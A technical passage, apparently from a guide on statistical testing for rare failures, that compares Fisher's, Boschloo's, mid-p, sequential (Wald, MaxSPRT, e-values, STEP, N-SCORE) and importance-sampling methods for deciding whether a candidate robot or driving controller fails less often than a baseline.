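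Boschloo (1970), in *Raised conditional level of significance for the 2 × 2‐table*, kept Fisher's test and raised its threshold. If Fisher's test at a nominal 5% has an actual error rate of 2%, the engineer can run it at a nominal 8% or 9%, for example, as long as the worst-case error rate stays under 5%. Boschloo found that the threshold could often be doubled in smaller samples, which increased power considerably. Keer proves that raising the threshold this way is the same as using Fisher's p-value to order the pairs in step 2. Boschloo's test rejects whenever Fisher's does and sometimes when it doesn't, so its power is never lower.

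The gain can be large in small experiments. Buhrman (1979), in *The computation of an unconditional critical level*, describes an early program for Boschloo's test. For 18 failures in 25 runs against 10 in 25, Fisher's one-sided p-value is 0.023 and Boschloo's is 0.013. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, conclude that unconditional tests such as Boschloo's keep to the significance level and generally have more power than Fisher's in small to moderate samples. *Nearly exact sample size calculation for powerful non-randomized tests* (2015) finds that, of the procedures it considers, Boschloo's test has the most power against almost all alternatives. In Keer's comparison of 14 tests, no test was best in every case. Some newer tests based on linear programming often had more power, but they may reject the null hypothesis at the 1% level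 and not at the 5% level on the same data, which would be awkward to explain to a regulator.

### What they cost with thousands of runs

Barnard's ordering takes a lot of computing. With 37,000 runs per controller there are about 1.4 billion possible pairs of failure counts, and at every step the program has to find the worst-case rate again for each pair that might come next. Graham Upton left the test out of a 1982 review of 22 alternatives because of the computing it required. Boschloo's test requires much less, because the program needs only one cut-off for each of the roughly 74,000 possible totals and then searches for the worst $p$. Free software runs Boschloo's test for moderate samples. R Documentation's *boschloo* describes one such function, which gives confidence intervals only for the odds ratio, but that ratio is practically equal to $r$ when failures are rare.

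The gain over Fisher's test almost disappears with thousands of runs. Step 4 covers every failure rate the two controllers could share, including one-half. At that rate, 1,000 runs of each controller would produce about 1,000 failures in total, the steps between possible p-values would be tiny, and Fisher's test would already give a false positive nearly 5% of the time. An unconditional test has to allow for this possibility even though nobody expects either controller to fail half its runs. After 4 failures against 0 in 1,000 runs each, Fisher's p-value is 0.062, and Boschloo's is still above 0.05.

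Approximations developed for small samples can understate the p-value in large ones. For more than 200 observations in total, Buhrman's program uses an approximation based on Boschloo's rule of thumb, adding two-thirds of Fisher's p-value to one-third of the p-value for the next more extreme split. For 12 failures against 4 in 10,000 runs each, this gives 0.029, but Boschloo's exact p-value is at least 0.036.

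A procedure by Roger Berger and Dennis Boos restricts the search for the worst common failure rate, the one that gives the largest p-value. The engineer calculates a confidence interval for the common rate, say at 99.9%, searches only inside it, and adds 0.001 to the resulting p-value to cover the chance that the interval misses the true rate. The test still keeps the false-positive rate at or below its stated level, provided the engineer chooses the confidence level in advance. The improvement is slight in ordinary small tables, but it can change the decision when failures are rare. For example, with 4 failures against 0 in 1,000 runs each, the procedure lowers the p-value to about 0.04.

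### Should the total be treated as fixed?

Egon Pearson (1947), in *The Choice of Statistical Tests Illustrated on the Interpretation of Data*, tried to end the controversy by matching the test to the design. He recommended Fisher's test when the experimenter fixes both sets of totals, and otherwise a calculation that also includes the probability of the totals observed. In a simulation comparison, the engineer fixes the number of runs but not the number of failures, so by Pearson's standard an unconditional test is appropriate.

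Fisher's side argues that the design doesn't matter, because the total shows how informative an experiment was but not which controller is better. In Fisher's example, as Keer tells it, ten seeds may grow white or coloured flowers, and nine come up, all white. If the calculation includes the chance that seeds fail to germinate, a bad gardener gets stronger evidence about flower colour than a good one from the same nine flowers, which is absurd. Barnard found this reasoning persuasive and withdrew his own test in 1949.

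Yates reduces the disagreement to whether the p-value should include the probability of the total number of failures. In the example with three observations per group, the 1/64 is the product of 20/64, the chance of three failures in total, and 1/20, the chance of that split given three failures. To show that the 20/64 doesn't belong in the p-value, Yates imagines two gamblers dealing five cards from each of two packs and betting that the first hand will hold at least three more red cards than the second. If each card is equally likely to be red or black, the overall probability is 0.055. Once the players know the total number of red cards, the probability becomes 0.103 for a total of five, 0.024 for four or six, and zero for two. A player who still uses 0.055 after seeing the total will lose money to one who uses the updated probability.

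Defenders of unconditional tests reply that an engineering team will use the same procedure on many candidates, so it needs to know how often the procedure goes wrong across all of them. Both kinds of test keep that long-run rate below 5%, but the unconditional test finds more real improvements. Samy Suissa and Jonathan Shuster add that its p-value is easier to explain, because it is the largest possible chance of such an extreme result if the experiment were repeated with the same numbers of runs.

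Yates, and Barnard in his later work, argue that Fisher's test appears weak only because people use a fixed 5% threshold. In their view, a statistician loses nothing by reporting the actual p-value or choosing a threshold from those available at the observed total. Upton rejected Fisher's test in the 1982 review, but this argument later changed his mind. The argument helps little when a company or regulator has fixed the threshold in advance, as it should if the people running the test want the candidate to pass.

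Berkson also objected that the total carries some information about the difference. This is correct in general, though the amount is usually small. In the discussion printed with Yates's paper, Barnard compared two particular hypotheses for the three-against-none table and found almost 14 times as much information in the split as in the totals. The objection is weaker still when failures are rare, because the total then follows a Poisson distribution with mean $n(p_A+p_B)$. That mean can take any value whatever the ratio $r$ is, so an engineer who knows nothing else about the rates learns nothing about $r$ from the total. An engineer who already has a million baseline runs does learn something, since an unusually low total suggests a safer candidate. Adding those runs to the test, with the biased coin for unequal $n$, uses that information.

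Keer recounts a more practical point from Richard Routledge. Researchers treated three of six fish tanks with ozone, and fish died in all three untreated tanks and in none of the treated ones. Fisher's p-value is 0.05 and Barnard's is 0.016, as before. But the researchers would have repeated the experiment if the number of tanks with deaths had not been three, the only total that could give a significant result. This made a total of three more likely than the binomial model allows, which invalidated Barnard's p-value. Engineers are tempted to do the same when a batch of simulations yields too few failures. Fisher's test remains valid if the decision to continue depends only on the total number of failures, as when a team runs both controllers equally often until it has 16 failures, but not if the decision depends on which controller has failed less.

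With thousands of simulations, the choice between Fisher's and Boschloo's tests seldom changes the conclusion, and Fisher's is simpler to calculate and check. With only 25 physical robot trials per controller, Boschloo's is better if the number of trials was fixed in advance.

### The mid-p correction

The mid-p value, a popular compromise, counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 12 failures against 4, the chance of exactly 4 heads in 16 tosses is 0.028, and subtracting half of it lowers the p-value from 0.038 to 0.025. The mid-p value takes no more computing than Fisher's test and in small samples gives roughly the same results as an unconditional test.

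At the 5% level, it lowers the number of baseline failures needed for significance by one in every row of the table above. Four baseline failures against 0 for the candidate are now enough, as are 11 against 4. In the running example with 10,000 runs each, power rises from 28% to 35%. If both controllers fail once in 1,000 runs, the false positive rate rises from 3.2% to 4.9%, close to the nominal 5%.

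An engineer who uses the mid-p test gives up the guarantee that the error rate never exceeds 5%. With 12 failures in total, the test accepts a split of 9 against 3, even though a split at least that favourable to the candidate occurs 7.3% of the time by chance. The method also does not prevent the average error rate over all totals from rising slightly above 5% at some failure rates. This may be a reasonable trade for a team screening candidates for further testing, but it is harder to defend in a safety case that states a maximum error rate.

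### Failures per mile or hour

Some tests aren't divided into runs. A car drives continuously and may fail several times, so the engineer counts failures per mile or per hour. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, each controller's count follows a Poisson distribution, and given the total, the candidate's count is again binomial. If the two rates are equal, the candidate's expected share of the failures is its share of the total miles or hours. J. Przyborowski and H. Wilenski published this test in 1940, and Barnard's 1945 note cites their paper.

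Suppose the baseline fails 8 times in 2,000 hours and the candidate fails 4 times in 4,000 hours. If their failure rates were equal, we would expect the candidate to have two-thirds of the 12 failures, or 8. The probability that it would have 4 or fewer is 0.019, so its failure rate is significantly lower than the baseline's at the 5% level.

The probability is exact only if the Poisson assumption holds. A controller that performs poorly in heavy rain may fail five times in ten minutes, and counting these as five independent failures exaggerates the evidence. If only the baseline drove through that storm, a difference caused by the weather could look like an improvement in the candidate. Counting the storm as one failure, or dividing the drive into separate episodes and scoring each as failed or not, removes most of the problem but leaves fewer failures to compare.

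## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

A fixed plan can waste a lot of simulation. Suppose the engineer has planned 37,000 runs of each controller, and after 15,000 the baseline has failed 15 times and the candidate once. Few people would want to run the other 22,000, and continuing would seem just as pointless if the counts were reversed. Sequential tests let the engineer check the counts as runs finish and stop once the evidence is strong enough, while keeping the chance of a wrong adoption at or below alpha. In the running example, the best-known of these tests saves about 40% of the runs on average.

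### Why an ordinary test can't be repeated

If an engineer applies an ordinary test after every failure and stops when the p-value first drops to 0.05, the overall chance of a false positive can exceed 5%. Each test has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, but every additional test gives the engineer another chance to stop on one.

If two controllers fail equally often and an engineer runs Fisher's exact test after every failure, the first possible false positive comes at the fifth failure. It requires all five failures to belong to the baseline, which happens 3.1% of the time. Comparisons that first reach significance with 7 failures against 1 add another 2.0%, so the false positive rate is above 5% after eight failures. It reaches 9.9% after 18 failures and 12.9% after 30. An engineer who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually.

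Snyder and colleagues showed the same problem in 2025 with Barnard's test, the unconditional exact test. For each of 45 pairs of success rates, they took the case of two equally good robot controllers that is hardest to distinguish from that pair. They simulated 400 comparisons per case, each with up to 500 trials of both controllers, and repeated the test as the trials came in. Barnard's test exceeded the 5% limit on false positives, while every sequential test they tried stayed within it. In a version with up to 100 trials, they made Barnard's test valid by dividing the 5% among the repeated tests, but it lost too much power to be competitive with the sequential tests.

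If a study stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive grows with the number of looks at the data. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated this rule in a two-group study with 100 looks and no real effect, and 37.6% of the simulated studies gave false positives.

### Wald's test on the stream of failures

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. It compares two specific hypotheses by computing, after each observation, how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. For the controllers, the hypotheses are that they fail equally often ($r = 1$) and that the candidate fails half as often ($r = 0.5$).

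As in Fisher's test with equal numbers of runs, each failure works like a coin toss. It belongs to the candidate with probability 1/2 if the controllers are equal and 1/3 if the candidate is twice as safe. A baseline failure therefore multiplies the evidence for the candidate by $(2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3$, and a candidate failure multiplies it by $(1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3$. Starting from 1, the evidence after $x_A$ baseline failures and $x_B$ candidate failures is

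$$E=\left(\tfrac43\right)^{x_A}\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x_B}$$

Wald's thresholds come from the two error rates. For an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%, the engineer adopts the candidate when $E$ reaches $0.8/0.05 = 16$, keeps the baseline when $E$ falls to $0.2/0.95 \approx 0.21$, and otherwise continues testing.

| Candidate failures | Adopt if the baseline has failed at least | Keep the baseline if it has failed at most |
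|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | never |
| 5 | 17 times | once |
| 10 | 24 times | 8 times |
| 15 | 31 times | 15 times |
| 20 | 38 times | 22 times |

An engineer who checks the results repeatedly needs stronger evidence than one who looks only once. With a single look, a split of 12 failures to 4 is significant at the 5% level under Fisher's test, but here it gives $E = 6.2$, far short of 16. In the last row, the engineer gives up on a candidate that has failed slightly less often than the baseline, because 20 failures against 22 are much more probable if the controllers are equal than if the candidate is twice as safe.

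The average length of the test follows from how fast the evidence grows. If the candidate really is twice as safe, each failure raises the logarithm of $E$ by an average of

$$\tfrac23\ln\tfrac43+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac23=0.0566$$

The logarithm ends at $\ln 16$ in 80% of comparisons and at $\ln 0.21$ in the rest, an average of 1.91. Dividing 1.91 by 0.0566 gives about 34 failures, compared with about 56 in the fixed design. This reduces the number of runs of each controller from 37,100 to 22,400. If the controllers are equally safe, the test ends sooner, after about 23 failures. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average when either hypothesis is true.

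These figures assume that the evidence lands exactly on a threshold. It usually overshoots a little, so real comparisons take slightly longer. The threshold of 16 is also an approximation, and it strictly guarantees only an error rate of at most 1/16, or 6.25%. An engineer who needs a guarantee of 5% can raise the threshold to 20.

With a hundred machines and one minute per run, stopping early saves only about five hours. It saves more when failures are rarer. For the simulated humanoids that fell once in 110,000 episodes, the average comparison would take about five weeks instead of eight.

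### When the guess at r is wrong

The engineer has to choose $r = 0.5$ before the first run, and the candidate may not oblige. Wald's approximations show how the test behaves at other true ratios, with a baseline that fails once in 1,000 runs:

| True rate ratio | Chance of adoption | Average failures | Average runs of each controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23 | 11,400 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 33 | 18,300 |
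| 0.6 | 60% | 38 | 23,700 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 34 | 22,400 |
| 0.2 | over 99% | 16 | 13,300 |

A wrong guess does not raise the false-positive rate, because the chance of adopting an equally safe or worse candidate does not depend on the guess. It reduces power instead. If the true ratio is above about 0.71, the evidence tends to drift downwards, and the engineer will usually reject a candidate that is a little safer. The fixed design does no better, as its power is also only about 23% when the true ratio is 0.8. An engineer who wants to detect a 20% reduction has to design the test for that and accept a much longer comparison.

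The test needs at most about 38 failures on average, whatever the true ratio, but a single comparison can run well past the 56 failures of the fixed design. The engineer can set a maximum and keep the baseline if the test reaches it. This slightly reduces the test's power without making it invalid.

### Wald's pairs and statistical model checking

Wald also proposed a test for two proportions. It pairs each baseline run with a candidate run and ignores every pair in which both fail or neither does. In each remaining pair, which controller failed can be treated as a coin toss, even when failures are common. When failures are rare, both runs in a pair hardly ever fail together, so the test is nearly the same as counting failures.

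Computer scientists adopted Wald's test for statistical model checking, which means simulating a model of a system many times to judge how probable an event is. *UPPAAL-SMC* (2012) describes a tool of this kind for timed automata, which are models of systems with clocks. The tool can test whether one event is at least as probable as another, using an extended form of Wald's comparison. For controllers, the two events would be failures of the baseline and of the candidate within a time limit.

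The comparison needs an indifference region, a range of ratios so close to 1 that the user would accept either answer. *Stochastic Semantics and Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata* (2011) sets this region with two parameters, $u_0 < u_1$. Wald's test discards pairs whose outcomes match, so it never finishes if every pair ends the same way, which is a serious problem for safe controllers. The paper's extended algorithm therefore also tests whether the two outcomes agree with a probability of at least $\theta$.

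An engineer has to set $\theta$ carefully. In the running example, the outcomes agree in about 99.85% of pairs, almost always because neither controller fails. With $\theta = 0.99$, the extra test could end the comparison because the controllers nearly always behave alike, even though one fails twice as often as the other.

### The maximised test for rare vaccine harms

Medical researchers who watch for rare side effects have much the same problem as the engineer. Cases arrive a few at a time, the researchers check them every week or month, and nobody knows the rate ratio in advance. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the US Vaccine Safety Datalink chose Wald's type of test because it needed to test its data weekly, and factories already used such tests to monitor production continuously.

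Surveillance teams now often use a maximised version, MaxSPRT, which removes the need to guess $r$. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* gives the procedure. At each look, the analyst finds the ratio that fits the data best and calculates the evidence for that ratio against no difference. If the best-fitting ratio points the wrong way, the evidence counts as zero. With 12 baseline failures against 4, the best-fitting $r$ is 1/3 and the evidence is

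$$\left(\tfrac{3/4}{1/2}\right)^{12}\left(\tfrac{1/4}{1/2}\right)^{4}\approx 8.1$$

compared with 6.2 for the guess of 0.5. Choosing the ratio after seeing the data inflates the evidence, so the analyst can't compare it with Wald's thresholds. The critical value has to come from a calculation made before surveillance begins, based on alpha, the number of looks and the amount of data expected at each look. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes a use of this test with monthly looks, which compared illnesses after vaccination with their background rates.

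*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most such methods assume that data from earlier looks never change. An engineer who corrects the scoring rule halfway through and rescores the old simulation runs breaks that assumption.

The other warning comes from the Datalink's first trials of its method. The older whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis appeared to cause fewer seizures in children than its newer replacement, the opposite of what the team expected from earlier studies. The raw data showed strong trends over time in recorded seizure rates. Changes over time could also distort a comparison of controllers if the baseline's runs came from last year's simulator and the candidate's from this year's. Running both controllers side by side prevents this distortion.

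### E-values: evidence without a stopping plan

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Wald's test and the maximised test both require a plan, but with an e-value the engineer does not have to decide in advance when to look or stop. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2022) constructs an e-value for comparing two proportions.

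With one run of each controller at a time, the construction goes as follows:

1. Guess the two failure rates, say 0.001 for the baseline and 0.0005 for the candidate, and take their average, 0.00075.
2. For each run, divide the probability of its outcome under that controller's guessed rate by its probability under the average rate.
3. Multiply the two results to get the e-value for the pair, and multiply the e-values of successive pairs.

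A baseline failure multiplies the evidence by $0.001/0.00075 = 4/3$ and a candidate failure multiplies it by $0.0005/0.00075 = 2/3$, the same as Wald's factors. A pair without a failure multiplies it by 0.99999994, so a million such pairs would reduce the evidence by only 6%.

The average is at most 1 when both controllers fail with the same probability, whatever it is. The comparison rate is the average of the two guesses, so the expected factors for a baseline run and a candidate run add up to 2. If one is $1+\varepsilon$, the other is $1-\varepsilon$, and their product is $1-\varepsilon^2$, which can't exceed 1. A candidate that is worse than the baseline lowers the product further.

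Turner and colleagues then use Ville's inequality, which can be explained with a gambling example. Someone starts with 1 dollar and, without borrowing, places a series of bets that are fair or worse. On average they can't finish with more than 1 dollar, whatever rule they use for quitting. Suppose they quit on reaching 20 dollars. If their chance of getting there were above 5%, their average would be above 1 dollar, so the chance is at most 5%. In the same way, an engineer who rejects the null hypothesis when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$ can look after every run and stop for any reason, and the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis is still at most $\alpha$.

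The engineer can also resume a comparison that ended without a decision. If a second team later simulates the same two controllers because the first results looked promising, the engineer can multiply the e-values from the two tests. Combining p-values by the usual methods would be invalid, because the first result influenced the decision to run the second test.

This freedom requires more runs. When the candidate is twice as safe, the evidence reaches 20 after an average of $\ln 20/0.0566$, or about 53 failures, compared with 34 for Wald's test. The difference is partly because the e-value test has no lower threshold. Wald's test stops without accepting a fifth of the good candidates, while an engineer who keeps simulating with the e-value will eventually accept all of them. If the engineer stops at 56 failures, the size of the fixed design, the power is about 65% instead of 80%.

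The guess matters here as much as it does in Wald's test. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with SWEPIS, a Swedish trial that compared inducing labour at 41 weeks of pregnancy with waiting until 42 weeks. The trial stopped early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the waiting group and none among 1,381 in the induction group. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.015, which is valid only if the numbers of women were fixed in advance. Turner and colleagues did not have the order of the births, so they simulated 1,000 possible orders. With rates guessed from earlier research, the e-value reached 20 before the sixth stillbirth in all 1,000.

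Those guesses were about 1 stillbirth in 10,000 for early induction and 33 in 10,000 for waiting. Each stillbirth in the waiting group multiplies the evidence by 1.94, and five raise it to 27. With a guess of $r = 0.5$, six stillbirths would give only $(4/3)^6 = 5.6$. Guessing a large difference builds evidence faster if the guess is right. But with the original guesses, a single stillbirth in the early induction group multiplies the evidence by 0.06, and it takes more than four in the waiting group to offset that.

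An engineer without a good guess can estimate one from the data, as long as the guess for each pair uses only earlier pairs. Turner and colleagues recommend a default under which the first failure leaves the evidence unchanged, because the estimated rates are equal until then. If the baseline failed first, a second baseline failure would multiply the evidence by about 1.7, while a candidate failure would multiply it by about 0.26. In their simulations, which were not of rare events, this default needed about as many observations on average as Fisher's test with a fixed sample. A correct guess about the difference needed considerably fewer, and a guess far below the true difference needed more.

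Stopping early exaggerates the estimated improvement. Wald's test adopts the new controller soonest when the old one has failed 10 times and the new one has not failed at all, which makes the new controller's estimated failure rate zero. Turner and Grünwald (2022), in *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond*, extended the method to other null hypotheses, such as $r = 0.8$. The values of $r$ that the data have not ruled out form a confidence interval that remains valid each time the engineer checks the results, so the engineer can stop at any time and still report a valid upper bound on $r$.

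### STEP: spending an error budget

Most engineers know roughly how many runs they can do, so they don't need a guarantee that holds however long testing continues. Snyder and colleagues designed STEP, published in 2025, to use that limit. The engineer sets alpha and a maximum number of runs, and a computer calculates before the first run which results will justify stopping.

The program keeps track of three numbers: the successes of each controller and the number of runs so far. Together they make up the state of the comparison. It also has an error budget, which releases alpha in equal instalments. With an alpha of 5% and a limit of 500 runs, each run releases another 0.01%. At each step, the program does the following:

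1. It calculates how likely each state is if both controllers have the same success rate, for about 100 different rates between 0 and 1. It leaves out comparisons that have already stopped.
2. It gives each state a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, and makes the sum of these probabilities as large as possible.
3. It keeps the chance of a false positive, at every one of the 100 rates, within the budget released so far.

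Step 2 is a linear programme, an optimisation problem that ordinary software solves quickly. The solution tends to reject in states that rarely arise when the controllers are equal, because rejecting there uses little of the budget. Some states on the edge of the region have a rejection probability between 0 and 1, so the decision there is partly random. A mirror-image rule lets the engineer stop and conclude that the candidate is worse.

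Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with a test based on Turner and Grünwald's e-values and with a method by Tze Leung Lai. Lai's method also sets a maximum number of runs, but it treats the observed success rates as if they followed a bell curve. It is close to optimal for very long tests.

They ran all three on simulated robot tasks, with Octo-Base, a general-purpose robot controller, as the baseline and its smaller version, Octo-Small, as the candidate. Each task had an alpha of 1% and a limit of 500 runs per controller. The table gives the runs of each controller before a decision:

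| Task | Success rates, baseline and candidate | STEP | E-values | Lai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 36 | 33 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 131 | 192 | 125 |
| Stack cubes (StackCube) | 0% and 3.0% | 225 | 329 | 417 |

Lai's method does about as well as STEP on the first two tasks. Only StackCube resembles a comparison of safe controllers. Its baseline never succeeds, and its candidate succeeds in 3% of runs. Swapping success with failure, and the baseline with the candidate, turns this into a comparison between a baseline that fails in 3% of runs and a candidate that never fails. The bell curve fits such lopsided data badly, and Lai's method needed almost twice as many runs as STEP on this task.

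One sequence of runs could be a fluke, so Snyder and colleagues also generated 400 new sequences with the same success rates. On average, STEP needed 266 runs, the e-values 328 and Lai's method 410. At 3%, those runs contain about 8, 10 and 12 of the rare events. Even when the engineer checks the results only once, Fisher's test at the 1% level needs at least 7 events for one controller and none for the other, so STEP needed about one event more than that minimum.

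StackCube is still very different from the running example. Its rare event is 30 times as common as a baseline failure in that example, and one controller never produced it, which is the easiest kind of difference for any of these tests to detect. It is still unknown how many runs STEP would save when the candidate fails once in 2,000 runs and the baseline fails once in 1,000.

A sequential test also can't make up for too few attempts. In a physical trial with a robot arm, two controllers put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 attempts, and none of the methods reached a decision. Snyder and colleagues calculated that if those were the true rates, even an ideal test designed using them would need about 500 attempts for 80% power.

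### Could STEP handle 100,000 runs?

The running example needs tens of thousands of runs, and STEP's calculations grow quickly with the limit on runs. The last step has about 250,000 possible states with a limit of 500 runs and 10 billion with a limit of 100,000, when STEP also has to solve a linear programme at each of the 100,000 steps. The total number of states over all steps grows with the cube of the limit, so it would be 8 million times as large at 100,000 runs as at 500.

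The grid of possible success rates would also be too coarse. With 100 points spread over the whole range, neighbouring rates are about one percentage point apart. If two controllers each fail once in 1,000 runs, their success rate would lie between 100% and the nearest grid point below it, so the program would not have checked the false-positive rate where the engineer needs it most.

The published method therefore doesn't scale to this problem, but an engineer could apply the same idea to failures instead of runs. If the controllers are equal, then in any of Wald's pairs with exactly one failure, either controller is equally likely to be the one that failed, whatever their common failure rate. The engineer therefore has to consider only one case instead of a grid of 100 rates. In the running example, 100,000 runs of each controller produce about 150 failures, which can be split between the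 controllers in only 151 ways. An ordinary laptop could solve this version, because all its steps together have about 11,500 states, fewer than one-twentieth of the number in the last step of the 500-run version.

The engineer would set the limit as a number of failures and spread the error budget over those failures. If time on the machines runs out before the comparison reaches that limit, it ends without a decision, which can't increase false positives.

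### Graded scores

All of these tests learn almost nothing from a run without a failure, and in the running example that is more than 99.9% of runs. In March 2026, Snyder and colleagues published N-SCORE, a sequential test that can use a graded score for each run instead. The score can be any number from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of a task that a robot completed. After each pair of runs, with baseline score $s_A$ and candidate score $s_B$, the evidence changes from $E$ to

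$$E\,\bigl(1+\xi\,(s_B-s_A)\bigr)$$

The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. The program chooses it from earlier runs to make the evidence grow as fast as possible. If the candidate's average score is no higher than the baseline's, the expected factor is at most 1, so this is an e-value test and the engineer can reject the null hypothesis once the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$. The proof establishes the usual guarantee, a limit on the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, but the printed theorem describes it as a limit on the probability that the null hypothesis is true after a rejection.

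Ordinary failure counts are a special case. If a run scores 0 for a failure and 1 otherwise, a baseline failure multiplies the evidence by $1+\xi$ and a candidate failure multiplies it by $1-\xi$. With $\xi = 1/3$, these are Wald's 4/3 and 2/3. N-SCORE thus has no advantage when the score is only pass or fail. On artificial pass-or-fail data, it needed 118 to 122 runs on average, depending on the version, while STEP needed 95 because it uses more of its allowed error rate.

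N-SCORE can reach a decision in fewer runs than STEP because it uses partial credit instead of pass-or-fail results. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed a study of robots doing household tasks, which compared a controller pretrained on many tasks with one trained from scratch on a single task. Each completed subtask earned equal credit, giving six to eight possible scores per task. For putting a container away in simulation, N-SCORE needed 33 runs of each controller and STEP needed 169. Over five simulated tasks, N-SCORE used 598 runs in total and STEP used 1,280, out of a possible 2,000. The difference was smaller on physical robots, where N-SCORE used 286 runs and STEP used 376, out of a possible 500.

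For a safety comparison, the engineer might score each run by how much room the car left between itself and the nearest obstacle, with 0 for a collision. This makes every run informative, but N-SCORE then tests whether the candidate has a higher average score instead of a lower failure rate. A controller can have a higher average score and still crash more often.

Suppose the baseline scores 0.80 in every run except for one crash in 1,000, and the candidate scores 0.85 except for one crash in 500. The candidate's average is higher, at 0.848 against 0.799. With the largest possible bet, each ordinary pair of runs multiplies the evidence by 1.05, so the evidence passes 20 after 62 pairs, probably before either controller has crashed. The engineer would have strong, valid evidence that the candidate has a better average score, and would install it even though it crashes twice as often.

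Partial credit for household tasks avoids much of this danger because each subtask is a step towards the success that the researchers care about. But how much room a controller leaves in ordinary traffic may be a poor predictor of what happens when a child runs into the road. A graded score can stand in for failures only if the engineer has shown, using controllers that have failed often enough to check, that differences in the score correspond to differences in the failure rate. Without that evidence, the score is better suited to early screening, where it can quickly eliminate candidates that drive badly even in ordinary conditions. The decision to adopt a controller would still rest on a sequential test of failures, which the engineer can apply to the same runs.

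## Simulating dangerous conditions more often

Even with early stopping, nearly every run ends without a failure and adds almost nothing to the evidence. Researchers who specialise in rare events therefore think the sampling limits efficiency far more than the choice of test does. In importance sampling, the simulator produces dangerous conditions more often, so it takes far fewer runs to observe failures, and the engineer corrects for the altered conditions afterwards.

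To see how slow plain simulation is, take the standard deviation of the observed failure proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and divide it by $p$. The result is the relative error, the typical error as a fraction of the rate itself:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For rare failures, the relative error is close to one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A thousand runs of the baseline give one expected failure and a relative error of 100%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, which requires 100,000 runs for the baseline and a million for a controller that fails ten times less often.

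### Weighting the results

Suppose that storms make up 1% of runs and that all failures happen in them. The baseline fails in one storm run in 10 and the candidate in one in 20, which gives the usual overall rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The engineer then sets the simulator so that half of all runs are in storms. Storms are now 50 times as common as before, so each storm failure counts as 1/50, or 0.02, of a failure. Other weather is about half as common as before, so a failure there would count as 1.98. If the baseline fails 100 times in 2,000 runs, all in storms, its estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 / 2,000, or 1 in 1,000.

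In general, let $\pi(x)$ be the density of condition $x$ in the operational profile, the distribution of conditions that the controller will meet in use. Let $q(x)$ be its density in the proposal, the distribution that the engineer simulates instead. With $c_i = 1$ if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,c_i,\qquad w(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the controller fails in condition $x$ with probability $f(x)$, the average of one weighted result is

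$$\int \frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\,q(x)\,dx=\int \pi(x)f(x)\,dx=p$$

The proposal cancels, so the estimate is unbiased for any proposal that gives some chance to every condition in which the controller can fail. The choice of proposal affects only the variance, which depends on the average squared result. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\int \frac{\pi(x)^2f(x)}{q(x)}\,dx\;\ge\;\left(\int \pi(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\,dx\right)^2$$

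with equality when $q(x)$ is proportional to $\pi(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The best proposal therefore favours dangerous conditions by the square root of their danger: if failure is 100 times as likely in one condition as in another, the engineer should simulate it ten times as often relative to its natural frequency. If the condition fully determines the outcome, the best proposal simulates nothing but failures, and each has a weight of exactly $p$. One run would then be enough, but building that proposal requires knowing $p$ already.

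### A predictor learned from weaker controllers

Engineers seldom know all the dangerous conditions, and a safe controller fails too rarely to reveal them. A simulated agent fails much more often earlier in its training. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues therefore used records of these weaker versions to train a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from the starting condition (the shape of the track or the humanoid's first pose) and the stage of training.

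They then estimated the finished agent's failure rate in three steps:

1. Draw a starting condition at its natural frequency.
2. Keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, or discard it and draw again. Discarding costs little because the network is much faster than the simulator.
3. Simulate the agent from each condition kept, and weight each failure by the inverse of that square root. A constant, estimated from many extra draws that need no simulation, puts the result on the right scale.

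The humanoid's true failure rate was about 1 in 110,000. Plain simulation needed 510,000 episodes to estimate that rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while the weighted method needed 15,000, or 34 times fewer. For the driving agent, the same accuracy took 11,000 episodes with plain simulation and 750 with the weighted method, about 14 times fewer. Finding a single humanoid failure took a median of 33 episodes, or about six minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Training the network took another 70 minutes.

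Estimates that are accurate only to within a factor of three are too imprecise for comparing controllers. If the worse controller's failure rate is estimated three times too low and the better one's three times too high, a halved failure rate looks like a 4.5-fold increase. If the same 34-fold reduction in runs applied to detecting a halving of the humanoid's failure rate, each controller would need about 120,000 runs instead of 4.1 million.

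Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, taken from different stages of training. After 500,000 plain episodes, about 10,000 per version, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the experimenter could only choose among them at random. Weighted sampling quickly exposed the weak versions and led to a choice that failed less than a third as often. To check the result, Uesato and colleagues ran 8 million plain episodes, which took 231 days of processor time. Later versions were not always safer than earlier ones, so an engineer can't assume that more training has improved a controller. The exercise did not limit the chance of a wrong choice, as a statistical test would.

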